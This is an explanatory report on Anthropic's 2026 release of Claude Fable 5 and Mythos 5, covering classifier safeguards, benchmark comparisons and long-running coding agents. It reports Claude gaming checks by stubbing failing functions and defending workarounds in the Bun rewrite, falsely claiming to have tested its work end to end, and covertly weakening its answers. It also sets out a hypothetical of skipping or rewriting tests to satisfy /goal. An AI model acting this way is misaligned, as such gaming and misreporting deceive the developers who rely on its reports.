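# Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: Anthropic's June 2026 release

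## What was released in June 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco, makes a family of models called Claude. On 9 June 2026 it released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters that keep it from answering on certain dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters and went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, at first defenders of critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the release, describes the two as configurations of a single large language model with the same weights. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions trigger no filter, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5.

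A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without any filter, so Anthropic keeps them private. Users send text to servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners and receive text back. A "release" here means access to this service, so the company can filter what passes through and switch the service off. This control depends on nobody stealing the weights, and Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered biological abilities through such a theft.

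The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Anthropic charges by the token, and at launch both forms cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic has not disclosed how many weights the model has or how its architecture works, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *Behold Mythos!*.

### The vocabulary of the safeguards

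Classifiers do most of the filtering. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks a request, or the answer to it, and marks it as allowed or blocked. Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. This handover is called a fallback.

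Many of the blocked subjects are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. A programmer looking for security holes in their own code may type the same words as a criminal looking for holes in somebody else's. If the classifier stops the programmer, that is a false positive. Anthropic chose to accept many false positives. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It is hard to know from outside how much larger the margin was than necessary, but one clue is that an August revision of the biology filters cut the fallbacks on that subject by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*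 (2026).

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, usually by wording a request in an odd way. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them, such as hacking tasks. Anthropic said at launch that ruling out universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. Developers look for jailbreaks by paying or inviting people to attack the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Two government bodies have tested Fable 5's safeguards: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce.

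Anthropic measures danger by uplift, meaning help towards causing serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. The same answer from a model can count as uplift one year and as little or none the next, once other tools offer it too. Much of the argument between Anthropic and the US government in June depended on this comparison with other sources.

Developers publish a system card with a model to report how they tested it and what they found. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. It covers one new model and how that model changes the last assessment, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of the company's models together. Anthropic publishes those reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger protections to thresholds of dangerous capability. The system card calls for some care because Anthropic ran most of the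 tests itself, though outside groups ran some, and has changed the text since publication. On 25 June, for example, it corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts harmfully against what people intend) from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

### The model tiers, and the decision of April 2026

For some years Anthropic had sold Claude in three sizes: Haiku, the smallest and cheapest, then Sonnet, then Opus. In April 2026 it added a tier above Opus and called models in it Mythos-class. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model too, although "Mythos 5" refers only to the restricted form of the June model.

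The first model in the new tier was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but did not put on general sale. A data leak had already revealed the model in March, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic held it back for computer security reasons, saying that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

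Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack, than at finding flaws. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times.

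These were Anthropic's own figures, and claiming that one's product is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made that point in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but still thought the caution was justified. His evidence included statements from maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, that the AI-written bug reports they received had recently gone from junk to mostly real. Those statements were about AI tools in general, so little can be inferred from them about Mythos Preview. Willison also checked Anthropic's claim that it had found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. He found a matching fix from March 2026, in code that was 27 years old.

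Anthropic gave the model to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, rather than selling it, so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software before attackers had similarly capable tools. The partners included AWS, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic also said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy Mythos-class models safely "at scale". It said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it would try new ones first on an Opus model, where a failure would matter less. In its June launch post, Anthropic restated the condition more firmly, saying the safeguards had to be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Neither statement sets a numerical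 threshold or names anyone other than Anthropic to decide when the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic decided nine weeks after the April announcement that its safeguards were good enough. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, research and labs, told Nolan that the timing had very much to do with the company's greater confidence in them. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. The company therefore had a commercial interest in finding the safeguards good enough, so the test results deserve more weight than the announcement, though the filing is no evidence that the safeguards were weak.

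Fable 5 was a new model, although some news coverage gave the impression that it was the April model with filters added. If anything, it was more capable than the April model, since Anthropic told Glasswing members to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The hazard that had kept Mythos Preview from the public therefore remained in June, inside a product that anyone could buy. The release was meant to test whether a developer can filter the answers of a model of a kind it has judged too dangerous for the public, and so make it public. Working filters would give people nearly all of the model's abilities without the few that could do great damage, but the model behind the filters had not been weakened, so if they failed, those abilities would be exposed too.

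### From April to November

The system card revealed a further limit, on help with building frontier AI models (the most advanced ones), under which Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. After a day of protest from researchers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), though it kept the limit in place. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic took both models offline because a US export control order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

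The two models came back in stages. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Secretary first allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and left Fable 5 under restriction. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. At that point, Mythos 5 was back only for a set of US organisations.

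Anthropic released two upgrades in the autumn, each again in a public and a restricted form. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covers the launch of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers the launch of Fable 5.2.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing | Willison |
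| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations | Anthropic |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic agrees to make its hidden limit on AI development visible, and revises the system card | Goldman; Anthropic |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models for all users | Kahn |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Axios |
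| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filters | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Axios |
| 9 November | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |

By November the tiers no longer separated the dangerous models from the rest as clearly as they had in April. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* shows Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from the lower tier, ahead of Fable 5.1 on all but one benchmark measure. On a test of hacking skill, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Security teams that want the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5, or even of Sonnet 5.5, now have to apply for them, much as they do for Mythos. When Fable 5.2's filters block a question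 about cybersecurity, most Claude apps still pass it to the older Opus 4.8, presumably because the newer Opus models are too capable to be the safe substitute.

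## Benchmark results against GPT-5.5 and other models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic reports results on more than forty benchmarks in the system card. The summary table compares the new model with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before the launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. For a few tests it adds Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer Google model from a cheaper line. The selection below shows whichever Google model scored higher, and a dash means that Anthropic's table has no score.

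| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Best Google model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 80.3% | 69.2% | 58.6% | 54.2% |
| FrontierCode (Diamond subset) | 29.3% | – | 13.4% | 5.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 88.0% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 70.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% (3.5 Flash) |
| GDPval-AA (Elo rating) | 1932 | – | 1890 | 1769 | 1314 |
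| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 38.6% | – | 14.5% | 36.2% | 33.6% (3.5 Flash) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | – | 59.0% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| CritPt | – | 28.6% | 20.9% | 27.1% | 17.7% |

In the first six tests, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools and without human help. In SWE-bench Pro, it must fix a problem in a real software project, which usually involves several files. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, has 150 similar tasks. The fix must pass tests that the model has not seen, and the quality of the code is also graded against a rubric. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. OSWorld-Verified has 361 ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a document or managing files, which the model does by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard.

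GDPval-AA tests models on producing finished work, such as reports, slides or spreadsheets, across 44 occupations. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs it by blindly comparing two models' work at a time and converting the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. In Blueprint-Bench 2, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior, and does this for 50 apartments in one session. Random guessing scores 0 and people score 58.6%.

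The last two rows depend more on knowledge and reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. CritPt has 70 physics problems written by working physicists, each about the size of an entry-level research project.

Some press reports compare a SWE-bench Pro score of 80.3% with 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Both numbers are in the system card, but 80.3% is the score of Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Fable 5 scored 80%. Confusing the two makes almost no difference here, but it would matter more on Terminal-Bench, where their scores are almost four points apart.

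Anthropic's lead was largest in programming. Fable 5 was 21 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro and scored five times as high on the Diamond subset of FrontierCode. The lead was often small elsewhere, at 2.4 points on Blueprint-Bench 2, 1.5 on CritPt (for Mythos 5) and 0.9 on Terminal-Bench. At launch, Anthropic called Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", which is consistent with the system card. Fable 5 scored lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash on a test of financial research, and it ended a simulated year of running a vending machine business with slightly less money than Opus 4.8 ($5,680 against $5,787).

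Anthropic also published two video game demonstrations. Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only raw screenshots, without maps or game-state data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even when helper software gave them extra tools. In Slay the Spire, a game about building a deck of cards over a long run, access to file-based notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gave these ratios without the underlying scores, so they are weaker evidence than the benchmarks.

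### Why the scores are not strictly comparable

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its filters on, and its scores include whatever Opus 4.8 answered after a fallback. This barely affected the SWE-bench Pro score. On Terminal-Bench, the filters triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and Opus 4.8 finished them, which probably explains most of the drop from 88.0% to 84.3%. That drop reduced the lead over GPT-5.5 from 4.6 points to 0.9. In ProgramBench, the model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. The cybersecurity filters block that kind of task altogether, so Anthropic reported a score only for Mythos 5. The table also has only Mythos 5 scores for Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. These scores measure the underlying model and may overstate the performance a paying customer would get.

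Outside testers had to decide how to count a blocked question. DeepLearning.AI collected their experiences in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published while both models were offline. The fallback is automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, which most testers use, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the tester has switched the fallback on. Vals AI, a testing company, published results both ways. Fable 5's score on its overall index dropped only slightly, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92% with every refusal counted as a failure. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.

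Neither of the two GPQA scores is obviously the right one. The higher score comes from a mixture of two models. The lower one is what a developer gets with the fallback off, but it is a poor measure of whether Fable 5 can do the science. Both scores would also change whenever Anthropic adjusted the filters.

Scores also depend on effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Higher effort costs more and usually, though not always, improves results. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5 at maximum effort, but on Terminal-Bench it ran its own models at a lower setting ("high"), while GPT-5.5 ran at "xhigh". In the vending simulation, Fable 5 did best at high effort, not at the maximum. Effort matters least to the conclusion on FrontierCode, where Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort.

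Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its actions. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench when the leaderboard's maintainer ran it in one harness, 83% when Anthropic ran it in the same harness, and 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex. Anthropic reported the highest of the three, which was fair to OpenAI. The spread between those runs is larger than Fable 5's lead, so the two models performed about equally on this test.

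A harness can also change the size of a lead. OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. When Anthropic supplied the documents as text, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 66.2%. Databricks, which made the benchmark, supplied page images instead, and Fable 5 scored 57.9% to Opus 4.8's 48.1%. Anthropic used the Databricks figures in its summary table. The new model's advantage seems to lie mainly in reading page images, so a customer whose documents are already text might see little of it.

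Most scores for rival models came from their developers' own reports or from public leaderboards, so nobody ran all the models under the same conditions. Those differences could easily produce a gap of one or two points, but are unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points alone. The use of these scores probably does not favor Anthropic, since developers have every reason to show their own models in a good light. Anthropic's summary table also has no column for GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version that OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5.5 in April.

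### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before the launch, with access from Anthropic, on the ten tests that make up its Intelligence Index. Fable 5 scored 64.9, about 3.5 points more than Opus 4.8 and about 5 more than GPT-5.5, at roughly twice Opus 4.8's running cost, according to The Decoder. It had the highest score on five of the ten tests. Opus 4.8 answered in its place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. That is more than the 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for ordinary use, but a benchmark contains far more hard science.

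These results put the models in the same order as most of Anthropic's table. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5, with fallback on 9% of questions, while Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis also scored Opus 4.8 lower than Anthropic did, so the filters cannot account for the whole difference. The gap between the new model and Opus 4.8 was just over 7 points in one set of results and 9 in the other.

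Anthropic copied the GDPval-AA ratings from Artificial Analysis, so they provide no extra confirmation. Fable 5's lead of 42 Elo points over Opus 4.8 also looks larger than it is. By the usual Elo formula, it means that the judge preferred Fable 5's work in about 56% of comparisons. The 163-point lead over GPT-5.5 corresponds to about 72%.

Artificial Analysis also runs a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers. Fable 5 scored 40, 7 points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The gain came mainly from more correct answers rather than fewer invented ones. Among models with published weights, larger ones tend to answer more factual questions correctly, so Artificial Analysis suggested that Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

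The research group Epoch AI found a narrower lead. The group combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives each model's score an uncertainty range.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 |
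| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |

The best score on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 amounted to a little over three months of progress, and its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro to about three weeks. The intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely, so Epoch's data don't clearly show which is better. Anthropic's table does not show that OpenAI already had a model this close.

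In mathematics the lead over the ordinary GPT-5.5 was clearer. Epoch ran both models in its standard harness at maximum effort on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems in four tiers. Fable 5 solved 87% of the first three tiers and 88% of the hardest, where GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. These scores are from the second version of the benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch's corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. Anthropic's table has a similar result on ArxivMath, which takes its problems from recent research papers. Mythos 5 scored 78.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.5%.

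Tests of agents gave more mixed results. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* puts the model far ahead in software engineering, in line with Anthropic's coding scores. But on Mercor's APEX-Agents test, Fable 5 came second with 45.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.4%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points, so Gemini's lead over Fable 5 is less certain than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5.

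GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. Fable 5's filters stopped it on about 35% of the tasks. With Opus 4.8's contributions included, Fable 5 passed 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The filters do not fully explain the gap, since GPT-5.5 still led by 23.8% to 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 did by itself. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the result compares two complete products.

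Fable 5 has no verified launch score on the well-known ARC-AGI leaderboard, which tests abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, declined to send the model its secret questions because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 prompts for 30 days.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also not published a time horizon for Fable 5 by August. To calculate a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the model several times on each, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the set contains too few tasks that hard. It added that warning in May, on the day it listed an early version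 of Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 would probably have been at or beyond the limit of the test. The problem persisted in November, when METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that measured how much Fable 5 helps people. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and gave each participant eight hours of working time to make the same AI training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. The pilot is closer to real use than most benchmarks because a person does the work with the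 model's help, but it covers only one task, of a kind at which Claude models are strong.

### How long the lead lasted

Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index for about six weeks, including almost three when it was offline. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's cheaper tier, overtook it in late July.

| Date (2026) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 (64.9) | Opus 4.8 (about 61) | GPT-5.5 (about 60) |
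| Late July | Opus 5 (61) | Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 (66) | Opus 5 (63) | Fable 5 (62) |
| 18 November | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The July figures come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which describes an index of nine tests, compared with ten in June. Fable 5's score fell from 64.9 to 60, then rose to 62.

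Opus 5's one-point lead in July would mean little by itself, but it was further ahead in office work. Artificial Analysis rated it more than 100 Elo points above Fable 5 on a new version of GDPval-AA and 146 points above it on another test of professional tasks, at a lower cost per task. Epoch's index still ranked Fable 5 first at the start of September, ahead of Opus 5 at 161.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, but the uncertainty is several times larger than the gaps between them. It seems that by late July these three models were about equally capable overall, and that Opus 5, the cheaper of Anthropic's two, was better for office work.

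In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder successor to the version in the launch table, compared with 42% for Fable 5, according to TechSpot. Mythos 5.1, the restricted form, scored 60.9%, so the filters still lowered Fable 5.1's performance on command-line work. Artificial Analysis found that the fallback models produced about 4% of the text in its tests of Fable 5.1.

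Fable 5.2 followed in November, and the comparison on Anthropic's product page shows how much models had improved since June. Fable 5 had led the launch table on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that span many apps, with 17.4%. In November, on a benchmark of the same name, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 41.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. This was one of only two measures in the November table on which another model beat Fable 5.2. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Mythos 5 had scored 64.5%, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%.

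METR (2026) also judged Mythos 5.2, the restricted form of the same model, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one AI research task and on information from Anthropic, which reviewed the text before publication.

OpenAI answered Fable 5.2 within about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis placed second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third a day later, a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon. Epoch's index put Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. But when Epoch gave those two and four other models real tasks from its own work, none of them met the standard that it sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

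## Long-running coding work and the goal command in Claude Code

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. Programming is well suited to examining that claim because compilers and tests can check many hours of work automatically. Anthropic's tool for such work is Claude Code, which lets a model read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

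### How an agent works for hours

Claude Code runs the model in a loop. The model reads the relevant files, makes a change, runs the tests, and tries again if something failed. When it judges the work finished, it replies to the user. Everything between the user's prompt and that reply is one turn. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes the ordinary way of working as a series of these turns, in which the developer checks each result by hand and then writes the next prompt.

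A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which Anthropic's API limits to a million tokens. File contents and test output can fill the window in a long session. Claude Code then compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with a summary, and the model continues from there. Summaries lose detail, so agents also write notes to files and reread them later. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens, which is more than one context window can hold, so that claim depends heavily on compaction and notes.

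An agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model with their own context windows. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and has worked at Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025. In May he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust.

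Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, which Claude wrote into a file for other agents to follow. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner had found that the copy that writes the code is biased toward getting it accepted. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work by stashing and resetting shared files, and he had to forbid those commands.

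Anthropic's guide to code migrations, which draws on this project, recommends tracking progress on disk. A script checks which translated files exist and puts the missing ones in the queue, so the work can resume after a crash without relying on an agent's memory.

### The goal command

Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) announced Claude Code's `/goal` command about four weeks before Fable 5 came out. The command does not depend on Fable 5, but it should be more useful with a model that can stay on a task for longer.

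The user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Claude starts work at once. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one from the Haiku tier. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason: the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. Otherwise, the goal ends.

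| Way of working | What starts the next turn | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn | The user's next prompt | Claude judges the task done, or needs more information |
| `/goal` | The end of the previous turn | The evaluator finds that the condition holds or never can, the user clears the goal, or an error occurs that the user has to fix |
| `/loop` | A time interval | The user stops it, or Claude judges the work done |
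| Stop hook | The end of the previous turn | The user's own script or prompt decides |

Errors that end a goal include a failed login, an exhausted credit balance and a conversation too long for compaction to shorten. Reaching a usage limit only pauses the goal. If Claude goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user. Setting a goal doesn't give Claude new permissions, so users who want to leave it running overnight have to turn on a separate automatic mode that approves commands.

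The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it can use only what has appeared in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to state one measurable result, how Claude should prove it, and what must not change along the way. Users can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the evaluator also checks this from the conversation, so the limit is less dependable than a software counter would be. A Stop hook takes longer to set up but is safer when a script can check the result, because the hook's script can run the tests itself.

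Since August, Claude has been able to propose a condition for the user to accept or decline, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026). This saves typing, but if the user accepts without reading the condition closely, the model doing the work also defines when it is done.

### A good goal and a bad one

Suppose a team wants to replace an old password library in its login code with a new one, and a developer types `/goal npm test exits 0`. The command `npm test` runs the project's tests, and an exit code of 0 means it reported no failure. If the tests were already passing, the condition holds before Claude has changed anything, so the evaluator can correctly report that the goal is met while the old library is still in place.

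Suppose instead that Claude switches the libraries and nine of the 60 login tests fail. Claude could repair the code, mark the nine tests as skipped, or rewrite them to expect the wrong behavior. The command exits with 0 in all three cases. The evaluator might detect either shortcut if it shows in the conversation, but the condition doesn't forbid it.

A better goal would have four parts:

- A search for the old library's name in the source code finds nothing.
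- All 60 login tests run and pass, with none skipped.
- A comparison with the version saved before the work began shows no changes to the test files.
- Claude stops after 20 turns if it has not finished.

The comparison has to use the version from before the work, because a check for unsaved changes would find nothing once Claude had saved its edits. Even this goal can miss problems that the tests don't cover. If the new library cannot read passwords stored by the old one, and no test tries an existing account, the goal will end successfully even though every existing user is locked out.

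Something similar happened in the Bun project, although Sumner used dynamic workflows, another Claude Code feature, instead of `/goal`. He wanted all of the code to compile, and Claude achieved this partly by replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. It also began writing long comments to defend its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within hours.

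Within eight days of the goal command's release, Tuszynski (2026), in *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command*, connected the command to the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A false report from Claude could also mislead the evaluator. Anthropic's system card describes a case from internal use in which the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. A condition that requires a command's output is therefore better than one Claude can satisfy with a summary.

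### The migrations at Stripe and Anthropic

Anthropic's main example at launch came from the payments company Stripe, which had early access. As Anthropic relayed it, Fable 5 took one day to carry out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines of Ruby, which would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. The two-month figure is an estimate, since no team did the migration by hand. The 50 million lines are the size of the whole codebase, and a migration of this kind makes one sort of change only where it is needed. Anthropic did not say what the change was, how many lines it touched or how long people spent reviewing it.

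Stripe was unusually well suited to such a job. Its article on its testing system describes roughly 1.2 million tests, which would take four months to run in sequence. Stripe runs a selection of them across many machines, so a build takes minutes. An agent working there could presumably find out quickly whether a change had broken something, which would be impossible in a codebase with few tests.

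Sumner published far more detail about Bun, so his project is better evidence, even though he works for Anthropic. The original version had 535,496 lines of Zig. The agents wrote the first Rust version at up to 1,300 lines a minute, and none of it worked. One stage of the repairs began with about 16,000 compiler errors. Eleven days after the start, the full test suite passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged more than a million new lines. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

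Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions. Claude Code adopted the Rust version in June, but when Sumner published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, other users could still get it only as a test version.

By then the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the translation and no longer did. In one, a step that updated a list sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished builds, so the code worked during development but failed in the released form. The tests contained more than a million individual checks and still missed these faults. The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs from the previous version, so users seem to be better off overall.

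Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, had no ready-made test suite for his own project, a translation from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. He ran the whole migration three times, discarding the first two attempts and improving the rules in between. Claude then wrote a broader set of tests, ran them four nights in a row, and found small faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

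### FrontierCode

Code that passes tests may still not be worth keeping. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR experiments in which models with high scores on older benchmarks often wrote changes that a project's maintainers would reject. Lu, Pan and colleagues built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept the work. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

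Every task has some requirements that a maintainer would insist on, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. Solutions that meet them all earn points on a weighted list of criteria that includes style and readability. Some requirements concern the tests the agent writes. The graders run those tests on the original, faulty code and require them to fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem.

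In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output looked the same, but the solution failed because a later change to where the function sends its text would not have affected the remaining lines.

| Model, at "xhigh" effort | Score, 50 hardest tasks | Pass rate, 50 hardest | Score, 100 hardest tasks | Pass rate, 100 hardest |
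|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 29.3% | 30.2% | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 25.5% | 28.2% |

Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the 50 hardest tasks, and 1.35 times as high on the 100 hardest, which include those 50. That fits Anthropic's claim that the lead grows with difficulty. But Fable 5 failed about 70% of the hardest tasks, so a developer would need to review its work on such problems before accepting it.

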